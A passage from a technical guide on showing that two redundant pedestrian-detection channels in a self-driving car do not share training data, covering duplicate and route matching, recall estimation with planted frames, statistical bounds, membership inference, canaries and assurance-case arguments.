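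Their results also show why an engineer should compare the labels of any shared frames. In ImageNet, 789 validation images had an identical copy in the training set, but 778 of the copies had a different label. A standard network scored 100 per cent on the 11 images with matching labels and 29 per cent on the others, so it had apparently memorised the training labels. Two channels trained on the same image with different labels may not have learned the same mistake.

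### Repeated routes

Two cars can pass the same bus shelter in different seasons and record images that neither a hash nor an embedding would match. If the files contain positions, the engineer can compare those directly:

1. Convert every position to the same coordinates and every time to the same time zone.
2. Divide the map into squares and list the frames from each dataset in each square.
3. For each vendor frame, look in its own square and the neighbouring ones for frames from channel A within a set distance.
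4. Compare the headings and times of each pair.

Frames recorded at the same place within a few seconds of each other probably come from one drive, or from two cars travelling together. If they were recorded on different days, they indicate a repeated route.

Public driving datasets contain a great deal of geographic overlap between training and evaluation data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured how often validation and test samples in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 lie within 5 metres of a training sample. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) did the same for NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for systems that plan a car's path, using a distance of 4 metres. Both papers then re-split the data by area.

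| Dataset and samples | Near a training sample, original split | After splitting by area |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, validation | 79.4% | 0.9% |
| nuScenes, test | 85.5% | 1.1% |
| Argoverse 2, validation | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Argoverse 2, test | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| NAVSIMv1, test | 89.6% | 0.2% |

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* used its new splits to retrain networks that draw road maps from camera images. Their mean average precision, on a 100-point scale, fell by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. The best camera-based method on nuScenes fell from 72.7 to 26.2. One network trained on the original split had drawn lane dividers, apparently from memory, where trucks and barriers hid them from the camera.

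Harder test areas could explain part of such a drop. Poh, Rösch and Stiller largely removed this problem by scoring models from both splits on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither group had trained on. Models trained on the new split scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point driving score than those trained on the original split, while a model without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For DiffusionDrive, one of these models, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same place and 0.7 points elsewhere, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On scenes that only the original-split version had trained on, its advantage was about 7 points, so having seen the place helped almost as much as having seen the scene itself.

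These results also support a particular threshold. Poh and colleagues counted a training drive if it passed within 5 metres with a heading within 15 degrees. The gap was largest within 2 metres and statistically indistinguishable from zero beyond 5. An engineer could start from these values, but they come from path planning and may not suit pedestrian detection. Because pedestrians move around a fixed road layout, a shared street may create less dependence between two pedestrian detectors than between two mapping networks.

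Studies disagree on whether memorised places matter. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in one model's score on a test that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated this with two other models on recorded scenes, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh, compared with 3.3 for the model without sensors. It is not yet known whether the effect persists on re-rendered scenes.

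Position matching can miss real matches and produce false ones. Tall buildings can shift a satellite-derived position by more than 5 metres, which hides a real match, and a car on a bridge can appear to be on the road below. A limit on heading also discards footage of the same street filmed in the opposite direction. The engineer can first run the comparison without that limit and count opposite-direction matches separately.

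### Measuring recall with planted items

An engineer cannot calculate recall from the matches alone, because nobody knows how many shared frames the search missed. The solution is to plant frames that are known to be shared. The independent reviewer is the best person to do this:

1. Draw drives at random from channel A's data and copy frames from them.
2. Alter the copies in ways a vendor plausibly would.
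3. Give them ordinary file names and mix them into a working copy of the vendor's frames, without telling the engineer which they are.
4. Have the engineer run the complete search with its final settings.
5. Count how many planted items the search found, separately for each kind.

Each kind of sharing needs its own planted items, because a search can be excellent at one and useless at another.

| Kind of sharing | What to plant | Method most likely to find it |
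|---|---|---|
| Identical file | Unaltered copies | Cryptographic hash |
| Altered copy | Recompressed, cropped or mirrored copies, or copies with blurred faces | Perceptual hash or copy detector |
| Same drive | Frames from a few seconds before or after those in A's training set | Embedding search, or matching by time |
| Repeated route | Frames from another drive along the same street | Matching by position |

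Adimoolam and colleagues tested their own search in this way. They built a set of 10,000 images with 5,000 planted duplicates, and pHash missed two, a recall of 0.9997. A simpler hash, based on average brightness, reached 0.9709 and produced 664 false matches. But the planted duplicates were all exact copies, mirror images or quarter-turn rotations, which the search was built to find, so the test does not measure how well it finds cropped or recompressed images.

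The number of planted items limits how precisely recall can be estimated. If the search finds 180 of 200 planted frames, recall is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 85 to 94 per cent. That interval assumes the 200 frames are independent. If they came from ten drives, the search might find all the frames from nine drives and none from the tenth, and the real uncertainty would be much larger. Kazempourradi and colleagues handle the same problem by treating each source image as one unit, however many altered copies they make of it.

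Planted items cover only the alterations that the reviewer thought of. A second check is to inspect pairs that the search rejected. *Pixelis* uses a random sample of pairs to estimate how many duplicates remain after filtering. In the running case, perhaps a few thousand of the 200 billion pairs are real matches, so a random sample would almost certainly contain none.

A more productive method is to take the closest candidate for each vendor frame and inspect some of those just beyond the threshold. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of 3D medical images, did this for 5,000 pairs. It found that 99 per cent of the pairs flagged by its perceptual hash were real duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs that the hash had not flagged. An assessor who saw only the first figure would wrongly conclude that the search had found almost all the duplicates.

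Even this misses duplicates that never became candidates. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image data, built its list of duplicates from candidate pairs found with one embedding. Three experts later examined 450 other pairs and found 17 duplicates that the embedding had missed. The engineer can guard against this by collecting candidates with two unrelated methods.

### From matches to an estimate

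Suppose the engineer searches all 200,000 vendor frames, reviewers confirm 3,600 matches, and the search found 90 per cent of the planted items. The estimate is

shared frames ≈ confirmed matches ÷ recall = 3,600 ÷ 0.9 = 4,000

This is 2 per cent of the vendor's frames, or 0.5 per cent of channel B's training data. If recall is between 85 and 94 per cent, the estimate ranges from about 3,800 to 4,200, so it could be above or below an agreed limit of 2 per cent.

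The calculation is reliable only if the real shared frames resemble the planted ones. Suppose 3,200 of the matches are recompressed copies, with 90 per cent recall, and 400 are heavily cropped copies, with only 40 per cent recall. The estimate becomes 3,200 ÷ 0.9 + 400 ÷ 0.4, or about 4,560 frames, which exceeds the limit. The engineer should therefore divide the number of matches of each kind by the recall for that kind before adding the results.

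Grouping the matches by drive can suggest how the two datasets came to share frames. For example, 4,000 matching frames scattered over hundreds of drives suggest repeated routes or chance purchases, but if they make up eight complete drives, that suggests someone sold the same recordings twice.

### When the search finds nothing

Now suppose the search has to detect heavily cropped frames, and its loose threshold produces too many candidates for reviewers to check them all. They check the candidates for 3,000 randomly chosen vendor frames and confirm no match. The search finds 40 per cent of planted frames with similar cropping.

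If a fraction *p* of the vendor's frames is shared and recall is *r*, each sampled frame has a probability *rp* of producing a match. The probability of no match in *n* independent frames is

(1 − *rp*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5 per cent, which is approximately

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*nr*)

With *n* at 3,000 and *r* at 0.4, the bound is 3 ÷ 1,200, or 0.25 per cent, which corresponds to 500 of the vendor's frames. With recall at 90 per cent the bound would be 0.11 per cent, and at 5 per cent it would be 2 per cent. Without a measured recall, the developer cannot calculate a bound. The brain-scan audit, for example, found no close match between different patients among 33,432 candidate pairs, but it did not measure what share of real near-duplicates its first screening step would retrieve.

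Veterinary scientists have long worked on the same problem, because a herd may be infected even if every animal they test is negative. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve*, for example, uses a method that accounts for the share of infected animals the test detects. The conclusion is that infection is probably below a stated level, not that it is absent. A developer should word a null result the same way.

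Animals in one herd infect each other, so ten from one herd reveal less than one from each of ten herds. Frames from one drive behave similarly, since a company that resells footage is likely to sell complete recordings. Suppose the 3,000 frames come from only 60 drives, with 50 frames from each. If the vendor shared complete drives or none, the sample contains 60 independent units. Keeping recall at 40 per cent per drive, the bound is the value of *p* that solves

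(1 − 0.4*p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

This gives about 12 per cent, or roughly 24,000 frames if the drives are equally long. The 3,000 clean frames are therefore compatible with nearly 50 times as many shared frames as the 500 they seemed to allow.

A recall of 40 per cent per drive is realistic if the search tends to find all of a drive's frames or none, for instance because the vendor cropped each drive's frames differently. If the search missed each frame independently, it would almost certainly find at least one of 50 shared frames, and the bound would be about 5 per cent. Planting complete drives shows which assumption is more accurate.

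Sharing may also fall between the two extremes, with only parts of drives sold on. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*

Here *b* is the number of frames per drive and *ρ* measures how strongly frames from the same drive agree (it is not the correlation between the channels' failures). Dividing the number of frames by *D* gives the approximate number of independent frames. If *b* is 50 and *ρ* is 1, *D* is 50 and the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 60 independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 278, and the bound is 2.7 per cent.

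The remedy is to sample more drives rather than more frames from each. The same principle applies to testing herds for bluetongue, a virus of cattle and sheep. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates that testing nine animals from each of 62 herds would be enough to detect infection in 5 per cent of herds, if 30 per cent of the animals in an infected herd carry the virus. Nine animals already give a 96 per cent chance of catching an infected herd, so testing more from the same herd would add little. Spreading the 3,000 frames over 750 drives, four from each, would lower the bound from 12 per cent to about 1 per cent without extra checking.

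### Deleted files and missing positions

A search covers only the files that still exist, which may not be the files the networks learned from. If channel A's engineers trained it on 1.2 million frames and later deleted 200,000 to save storage, a comparison with the surviving million could show no overlap even though the deleted frames came from the vendor. The same problem arises if the developer finds shared frames, removes them from channel B's folder and repeats the search without retraining the network. The second search will show no overlap, even though channel B was trained on the shared frames.

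The training manifest can show which of channel A's files are missing and partly make up for their loss. An engineer can look up a vendor file's SHA-256 hash in an old manifest even if channel A's copy no longer exists. This finds only identical files, but a developer who also stores a perceptual hash and an embedding for every frame at training time makes it possible to search for near-duplicates later. Rival suppliers that refuse to exchange images could exchange these hashes and embeddings instead. This could still reveal what the images show, because researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from several kinds of perceptual hash, as Kazempourradi and colleagues point out.

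Missing positions limit recall. If only 30 per cent of the vendor's frames carry a position, position matching cannot find more than 30 per cent of repeated routes. Repeated routes may also be more common among the frames without positions, since a vendor that has sold the same footage twice has a reason to remove its positions. The developer should report those frames as unchecked for repeated routes and not count them as clean.

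### Thresholds chosen after the result

Engineers often choose a similarity threshold by looking at the matches it produces. *FineVision* (2025), which describes a large collection of images and text, reports choosing 0.95 this way. False matches, such as charts with the same layout but different numbers, scored just above that value, and real duplicates of hand drawings scored just below it. This is a sensible compromise for cleaning a dataset, where a few mistakes do little harm.

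The same habit can mislead in a safety case. Suppose a distance threshold of 10 gives 3,600 confirmed matches, and the engineer then decides that only matches within a distance of 4 are "true" copies, which leaves 900. The assessor cannot tell whether the engineer made the change for a technical reason or because it was convenient, and the same problem arises when a limit on sharing is set after the search. Dividing the 900 by the recall measured at 10 would also be wrong, because fewer of the planted items match at the stricter threshold.

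A developer can copy the way Kazempourradi and colleagues set their thresholds. They take images known to have no match in the collection, use half to set the threshold for a chosen rate of false matches, and measure the actual rate on the other half. For channel A, such images could come from a country where its cars have never driven. The engineer then measures recall with planted items, and only then runs the search on the vendor's frames.

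### Overlap that nobody wrote down

The studies of public datasets show that a search can reveal overlap that documentation does not. Several research groups had published results on AICrowd, a popular benchmark, before Adimoolam and colleagues found that more than nine in ten of its validation images were also in the training split. Such overlap can go unnoticed without anyone lying about the data. It affected results, with one model scoring 79.7 on test images that had a copy in the training set and 65.4 on the rest. Some models even reproduced mistakes in the training labels.

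Even an accurate log doesn't record another supplier's drives, so the engineer should search channel B's 600,000 documented frames as well as the vendor's 200,000. The logs for the documented frames provide the positions and times needed for the search, and the search can also expose errors in the logs. If a frame from channel B and one from channel A differ only by recompression, but their logs give different cars and dates, at least one of the logs is wrong.

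## Inferring shared training data from the models alone

The developer cannot compare the two sets of training files if one is unavailable. Suppose an outside supplier built channel A and has since deleted its million training frames, or refuses to share them. The developer still has the vendor's 200,000 frames and can run channel A's network on any image. Membership inference uses a trained model's behaviour to judge whether a particular item was in its training data. Privacy researchers developed it to answer questions such as whether someone could tell from a medical model whose records it was trained on, and they call their methods attacks.

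Training lowers a network's loss (its error measured against the labels), so the loss is often lower on training items than on new ones. An unusually low loss on the vendor's frames would suggest that channel A learned from them.

### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

A low loss proves little by itself, because some frames are easy. Almost any detector finds a pedestrian in a red coat on an empty crossing. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), allows for the difficulty of each item. For one of the vendor's frames, the developer would:

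1. Train many comparison models, similar to channel A's network, on random samples of driving data. Half the samples include the frame and half do not.
2. Run every comparison model on the frame and record *p*, its confidence in the correct label. Convert *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives scores with a roughly bell-shaped distribution.
3. Fit one normal curve to the scores of the models that learned from the frame, and another to the scores of those that did not.
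4. Run channel A's network on the frame and find the height of both curves at its score. The first height divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.
5. Flag the frame as a probable training item if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Suppose models trained on the frame have an average score of 5 and the others an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If channel A's network is 99 per cent confident, its score is about 4.6 and the likelihood ratio is about 3.3, which is mild evidence that it was trained on the frame.

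Carlini and colleagues trained 256 comparison models for most of their experiments, though the benefit tapered off after 64. Their small image classifiers took six minutes each to train. If channel A's network took three days to train, 256 copies would take more than two years on the same equipment, although the same copies can be used for all the vendor's frames. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) report better results in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* with less than 5 per cent of the computation, using a few models trained to imitate the target.

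The comparison models must also resemble the target. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of security in vehicle vision, lists similar structure and similar training data as conditions for success. Carlini and colleagues found that a wrong guess about data augmentation (the random cropping and flipping of training images) did more harm than a wrong guess about the architecture, which did little. Comparison models trained on images from a different source also detected fewer members. A developer who has never seen channel A's data would struggle to avoid such a mismatch.

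### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

A test's true-positive rate is the share of training items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other items it flags by mistake. If channel A learned from none of the vendor's 200,000 frames, a test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would still flag about 10,000 of them. At 0.1 per cent, it would flag about 200.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that flags an image as training data if its loss is below a fixed threshold. On an equal mix of training images and new ones, the attack was 60 per cent accurate. But among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right for only 48 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it found almost no training images, while the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4 per cent of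 them.

Researchers report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, often 0.1 per cent. At that setting, random guessing would also flag 0.1 per cent of the training images, so a true-positive rate near 0.1 per cent means the test does little better than chance.

### What current tests can detect

Good training practice removes most of the signal. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, attacked more than 1,000 image classifiers trained in different ways. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the likelihood-ratio attack found 19.56 per cent of the training images without augmentation and 0.18 per cent with several kinds of augmentation combined. The classifier's accuracy on new images rose from 77 to 89 per cent, so a supplier would have good reason to train this way even if it were not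 trying to hide its training data.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The attack identified 10.3 per cent of the training images under ordinary training, 2.7 per cent with stronger measures against overfitting, and 0.5 per cent when the network also started from pretrained weights. The test closest to a road application used 51,839 images of German traffic signs. The attack identified 0.27 per cent of the training images under ordinary training and 0.11 per cent with both changes, which is hardly better than guessing.

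Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues also found that dividing the model's average loss on new data by its average loss on training data predicts whether the attack will work and takes little computation. The ratio was 71 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 1.01 for the better-trained traffic-sign network. Channel A's supplier could report this ratio without releasing any images, if it calculated the training loss before deleting the data. If the ratio is close to 1, the assessor should expect membership inference to reveal very little.

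Even when the attack flags images, another run may flag different ones. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 twelve times, changing only the random seed. At a very strict false-positive rate, the runs together flagged 4,833 images, but only 367 of them were flagged in every run. The ranking of images by score was more stable. An assessor should not treat the frames flagged in one run as a list of shared frames.

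Access to the network's internal values may help. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues describe the benefit found in earlier work as marginal, but *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial improvements at low false-positive rates on several image classifiers. For each candidate image, the method constructs another image that amplifies differences in the network's internal response. The developer could try this if the supplier provides channel A's weights, but would first need to test it on a network trained as carefully as channel A's.

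Object detectors have received less attention than classifiers. Park and Kang (2020) presented the first attack on them in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*. They drew a detector's predicted boxes on a blank image and trained a second model to predict from the drawing whether the original image was in the detector's training data. They reported success against two common types of detector, but their work came before the argument for evaluating attacks at low false-positive rates. A developer who cites it should supply the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

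*The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023) describes an attack that uses the time a YOLO detector takes to process an image. The experimenters trained the detector on 2,000 photographs for 6,000 steps of 64 images, so it saw each photograph about 190 times. With the same number of steps, channel A's network would see fewer than half of its million frames, so it would have much less opportunity to memorise individual frames.

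Most of the evidence on very large models comes from systems that process language, alone or with images. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that such models usually train on their huge datasets for only a few passes, which leaves a weaker trace of any one item. The same may be true of a large road detector, but this would need to be measured on one.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

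Membership inference is much better at showing that a model was trained on particular data than at showing that it was not. This makes it more useful to a copyright owner who suspects a company of using their photographs than to the developer of channels A and B, who needs evidence that the two channels do not share training data.

Suppose a test has a true-positive rate of 5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and that the assessor starts with a 30 per cent probability that channel A learned from a particular frame. If the test flags the frame, the likelihood ratio is

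0.05 ÷ 0.001 = 50

and the probability rises to about 96 per cent. If the test does not flag it, the ratio is

0.95 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.95

and the probability falls only to about 29 per cent. The test misses 95 per cent of training frames, so a clean result is almost as likely for a frame that channel A learned from as for one it did not.

The table repeats the calculation with the rates that Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues measured. Each row starts from 30 per cent.

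| Network and training | True-positive rate | Probability after a detection | Probability after no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10.3% | 98% | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 2.7% | 92% | 29.4% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting and pretrained weights | 0.5% | 69% | 29.9% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 0.27% | 54% | 30.0% |
| Traffic signs, less overfitting and pretrained weights | 0.11% | 32% | 30.0% |

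These figures favour the test because the experimenters set its threshold using the target's own training data, which the developer does not have. To lower 30 per cent to 5 per cent with one clean result, the test would need a true-positive rate of about 88 per cent at the same false-positive rate.

A detection is also less convincing when sharing was unlikely to begin with. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) ask that at least 95 per cent of flagged items be real training items when one in ten candidates is a training item. At that rate, the test with a likelihood ratio of 50 would reach only 85 per cent.

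The developer might be able to show that a network did not train on one kind of frame, the kind it gets badly wrong. For the 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with the highest loss, the simple attack of Carlini and colleagues was always right that the network had not trained on them. That network had fitted all its training images, so an image it got badly wrong was almost certainly not among them. A high loss gives less assurance if the network was trained with heavy augmentation. The network that Rahmani and colleagues trained with every technique still misclassified about 5 per cent of its training images.

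Clearing frames this way also assumes that both channels used the same labels. If channel A's annotators left out a half-hidden pedestrian whom channel B's annotators marked, channel A's network could have a high loss on channel B's label because it was trained on the frame without that pedestrian marked. The developer would then clear a frame that both channels were trained on.

### Whether anyone can know the false-positive rate

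The calculations so far assume that the developer knows the false-positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that, for a large commercial model, people outside the company usually cannot know this rate.

A false positive occurs when the test flags a frame that the model did not learn from. To measure how often this happens for a particular frame, the developer would have to retrain channel A's network many times on its real dataset without that frame and count how often the test still flags it. The developer cannot do this without knowing the rest of the dataset and the training procedure, and even then may not be able to afford the retraining.

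A common substitute is to test frames that cannot have been in channel A's training data, such as footage recorded after its training ended. But the new footage may differ from the vendor's in season, traffic or camera. If the network performs better on summer streets than on winter ones, it may have a lower loss on the vendor's summer frames even if it was trained on none of them. Zhang and colleagues point to the same flaw in tests of language models that compare older articles with articles about later events.

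Choosing items from just before and just after data collection ended makes the groups more alike but limits the test to that short period. The reported end date may be wrong, and the company may have stopped collecting from a given source much earlier.

A problem remains even when the frames are perfectly matched, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with an extreme case. In their example, half of all networks trained without a certain frame would still have a very low loss on it, while every network would have a high loss on every other new frame. The real false-positive rate for that frame is 50 per cent, but a developer who tests other new frames will measure a rate of zero, however many they test.

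The objection mainly concerns detections, because Zhang and colleagues ask how someone could prove that a model used their data. A similar problem affects independence claims. To interpret a test that finds no shared data, the developer needs its true-positive rate, and measuring that directly would mean retraining channel A's network with the vendor's frames included. Trial networks can give an estimate, but only if they memorise about as much as channel A's network does.

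The objection is weaker if the supplier cooperates. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference where the people running it control the data and can retrain the model. A supplier that still had its data could run such a test for the assessor, but comparing the files directly would be easier and more reliable.

### Neighbouring frames

A further problem with driving video is that a network can respond to a frame it was not trained on as if it had been. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, took images that an attack had correctly identified as training items and searched a separate public collection for similar ones. They then ran the attack on these similar images, none of which the network had been trained on.

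The likelihood-ratio attack's false-positive rate on look-alikes was about 3 times its ordinary rate on a set of house numbers, and 32 and 103 times on two CIFAR-10 networks, the last a rise from 0.011 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Some other attacks did worse. The networks were small and overfitted, so the multipliers may differ for a road detector. Rezaei and Liu concluded that the attacks can identify a group of similar images that the network has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which of them it was trained on.

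They compare this with tests of firearms examiners. In early studies, the gun that had fired the ammunition was always among the choices, and the false-positive rate was 0.02 per cent. In a later study that did not always include that gun, the rate was 1.5 per cent.

Driving footage contains many similar scenes. If channel A's own cars filmed the same junction as the vendor's, the test might flag the vendor's frames even though the supplier never bought any. If this raises the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 3 per cent and the true-positive rate is 5 per cent, a detection multiplies the odds of a shared frame by about 1.7 instead of 50.

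Such a detection may still matter to the safety case. It is weak evidence that the channels share a file, but it may be better evidence that they learned from data recorded in the same place. The developer should decide beforehand which of these claims the test is meant to check, and measure the test's error rates with frames from other drives along the same streets.

### Canaries, watermarks and data extraction

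Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem of the missing counterfactual. The most useful for driving data is a canary, an artificial item chosen at random and planted in the data before training.

For example, the vendor could draw 1,000 small patterns, choose one by lottery and add it to some of its frames before selling them. Years later, an assessor adds each of the 1,000 patterns in turn to the same street scenes and ranks them by channel A's loss. If the network never learned from the vendor's frames, the lottery result could not have influenced it, so the chosen pattern is no more likely than any other to come first. The probability that it ranks among the best *k* of *N* patterns by chance is at most

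*k* ÷ *N*

A test that requires the pattern to rank first among 1,000 candidates therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 per cent, which can be established without retraining the network. This bound holds only if the pattern was chosen truly at random and has not spread into other data that channel A might have used.

A canary must be in the vendor's frames before a network is trained on them. Canaries therefore belong with the contemporaneous records, and a developer who wants to use them should write them into the contract with the vendor. The absence of a canary is informative only if a network trained on the frames would have learned it. A supplier may crop the pattern out, or the detector may not learn it because it is irrelevant to detecting pedestrians. The developer can estimate how likely a network is to learn the canary by training trial networks on frames that contain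 it and counting how many show it when tested.

Making a canary more memorable may be unsafe. When Carlini and colleagues added unusual images to a training set, those with random, mostly wrong labels were the easiest to detect. Deliberately mislabelled pedestrians would likewise be easy to trace, but they could teach the detector to make mistakes.

The second kind of evidence is a watermark, a faint statistical pattern spread through the data. The experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite are on language models, and they found a detectable trace even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. The pattern can reappear in the text a language model writes, but a pedestrian detector produces only boxes and scores, which have much less room for it.

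Data extraction means getting the model to reproduce a training item, such as several sentences of a newspaper article. A long and distinctive match is very unlikely to occur by chance. The method suits models that generate text or images, but Rezaei and Liu (2020) note in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that there is no simple way to retrieve memorised items from a model that only classifies. The same problem is likely to arise with a pedestrian detector.

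### Pooling many frames

A clean result for a single frame changes the odds very little, but the developer has 200,000 frames. Dataset-level inference combines evidence from many items to test whether a model learned from the collection as a whole.

Take 100 unrelated frames and assume that channel A learned from all of them or none. With the rates used before, the likelihood ratio for no detections at all is

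(0.95 ÷ 0.999)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0065

and the probability of sharing falls from 30 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Pooling can therefore turn weak results into strong evidence for the independence claim, if its assumptions hold.

The all-or-none assumption is often wrong. If the supplier bought only 2 per cent of the vendor's frames, a sample of 100 would contain about two of them, and the test would probably miss both. The developer would have to test all 200,000 frames and look for a small excess of detections:

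| | Expected detections |
|---|---|
| No shared frames, 0.1% false positives | 200 |
| 4,000 shared frames, 0.1% false positives | 396 |
| No shared frames, 0.2% false positives | 400 |

An error of only 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate would look the same as 4,000 shared frames. If the real rate were lower than the developer believed, the error could hide shared frames. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found errors of this kind when they set thresholds without using the target's data. On one group of CIFAR-10 networks, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent and got 0.033 per cent on average. Testing more frames does not help, because the same error affects all of them.

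As in the search for duplicates, frames from one drive are not independent evidence, so the developer should sample many drives.

Instead of counting detections, the developer could compare channel A's average loss on the vendor's frames with its average loss on similar frames that were not in its training data. If the supplier trained the channel carefully, the difference will be small. In the better-trained traffic-sign network that Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues studied, the average loss was 0.3145 on training images and 0.3175 on new ones. If we assume that individual losses had a standard deviation of 0.3, the developer would need more than 200,000 independent frames in each group to detect such a difference reliably. The vendor's frames would not be enough, because they come in drives and frames from the same drive are not independent.

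The unseen frames are hard to choose. Zhang and colleagues criticise a method by Maini and colleagues in which an author compares a published text with unpublished drafts. The finished text differs from its drafts, and a model can become familiar with it through other people's quotations without learning from the original. For driving video, unsold frames from the same drives closely resemble the sold frames, so if channel A learned from the sold frames, it may also have a low loss on the unsold ones. The difference in loss would then shrink, and channel A would appear not to have trained on the sold frames. Frames from another city avoid this problem but may be easier or harder for other reasons.

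A vendor could solve much of this before the sale by choosing at random which complete drives to sell and keeping the rest sealed. The assessor could later compare channel A's loss on the two groups, then reassign the drives to groups at random thousands of times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. As with a canary, the random choice gives a known false-positive rate. The vendor should keep drives along the same route in the same group.

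### Testing for a common ancestor

If both training sets are lost, the developer has no frames to test and can only compare the two networks. The comparison may still reveal whether they started from the same pretrained weights, which comparing the final datasets would miss. Starting from pretrained weights is common, and it also makes membership inference harder, as the results on CIFAR-10 show.

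An engineer with access to both sets of weights can compare them layer by layer. Networks that started from separate random values should have nearly unrelated weights. For a layer with a million weights, the cosine similarity between two random sets centred on zero is usually within about 0.002 of zero. Two networks that started from the same pretrained weights and had only brief further training are likely to be far more similar.

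The method assumes that the layers have the same shape and that their neurons are in the same order. Someone can reorder the neurons without changing what the network does, so the engineer should first match the neurons between the two networks. Training can also give unrelated networks some common structure. The engineer therefore needs control pairs, networks of the same design with separate starting weights, to show how much similarity to expect without a common ancestor.

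A public ancestor is easier to check for because the engineer can download commonly used pretrained networks and compare each channel with them separately. This works even if the two suppliers won't show each other their weights, provided that both let the assessor run the comparison.

If the supplier allows only queries, the engineer can give both networks strange images, such as scrambled street scenes, and see whether they make the same odd predictions. Controls matter even more here, because unrelated networks may also agree. Gottschalk and colleagues found that the choice of starting weights barely changed the correlation between two networks' errors, so similar mistakes are a poor sign of common ancestry.

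A close match between two networks' weights is strong evidence of a common ancestor, but the lack of a match is weaker evidence against one. Long retraining can erase the resemblance, and a supplier may transfer only some of the layers. One network may also have learned from another's outputs, which passes on behaviour without copying weights. If the same auto-labelling model drafted the labels for both channels, comparing their weights would probably not reveal this.

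## Representing remaining doubt in an assurance case

The safety case has to record both the result of an overlap search and the search's known weaknesses. For the two pedestrian detectors, it might claim that the undocumented frames in B do not materially overlap A's data, and support this with two items of evidence. Channel A's collection log, written at the time, gives a source for each of its million frames and lists no purchase from the vendor. The fingerprint search, run years later, compared the vendor's 200,000 frames with channel A's files, and reviewers confirmed no match. The developer and assessor agreed beforehand that overlap becomes material at 2 per cent of the vendor's frames, or 4,000.

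Either item could be wrong or irrelevant. Clause 8.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the evaluation of such an argument, and researchers have proposed several qualitative and quantitative methods for doing it.

### A separate argument for confidence

Many safety cases mix statements about the vehicle with statements about the quality of the paperwork. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose separating the two in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). The safety argument contains only claims that bear directly on a hazard, such as "channel B still detects the pedestrian when channel A does not". A separate confidence argument gives a sceptical reader reasons to accept each step.

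The developer connects the two at assurance claim points, the marked steps that also appear in ISO's draft annex. The third version of SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) added claim points to GSN, a widely used notation for drawing safety arguments as boxes and arrows.

To link the search report to the claim, the developer has to argue that the evidence is both trustworthy and appropriate. Trustworthy evidence is free from flaws, which here means that the engineer ran the final version of the program on the right files and copied the result correctly. The evidence is appropriate if a visual search can detect the kind of sharing the claim rules out. Hawkins and colleagues observe that trustworthiness is usually easier to argue. That holds for the search, because a second engineer can repeat the run in an afternoon but may not know how the vendor edited its footage.

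An assurance deficit is any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. For each deficit that remains, the developer argues either that serious counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or that the rest of the safety case does not depend much on the gap. For example, if the search cannot recognise heavily cropped frames, the developer might show that the vendor's frames still have the camera's full resolution and field of view, which makes heavy cropping unlikely. If neither argument works, the developer can change the design, restrict where the vehicle operates, improve the existing evidence or add another source. The effort should be in proportion to the risk.

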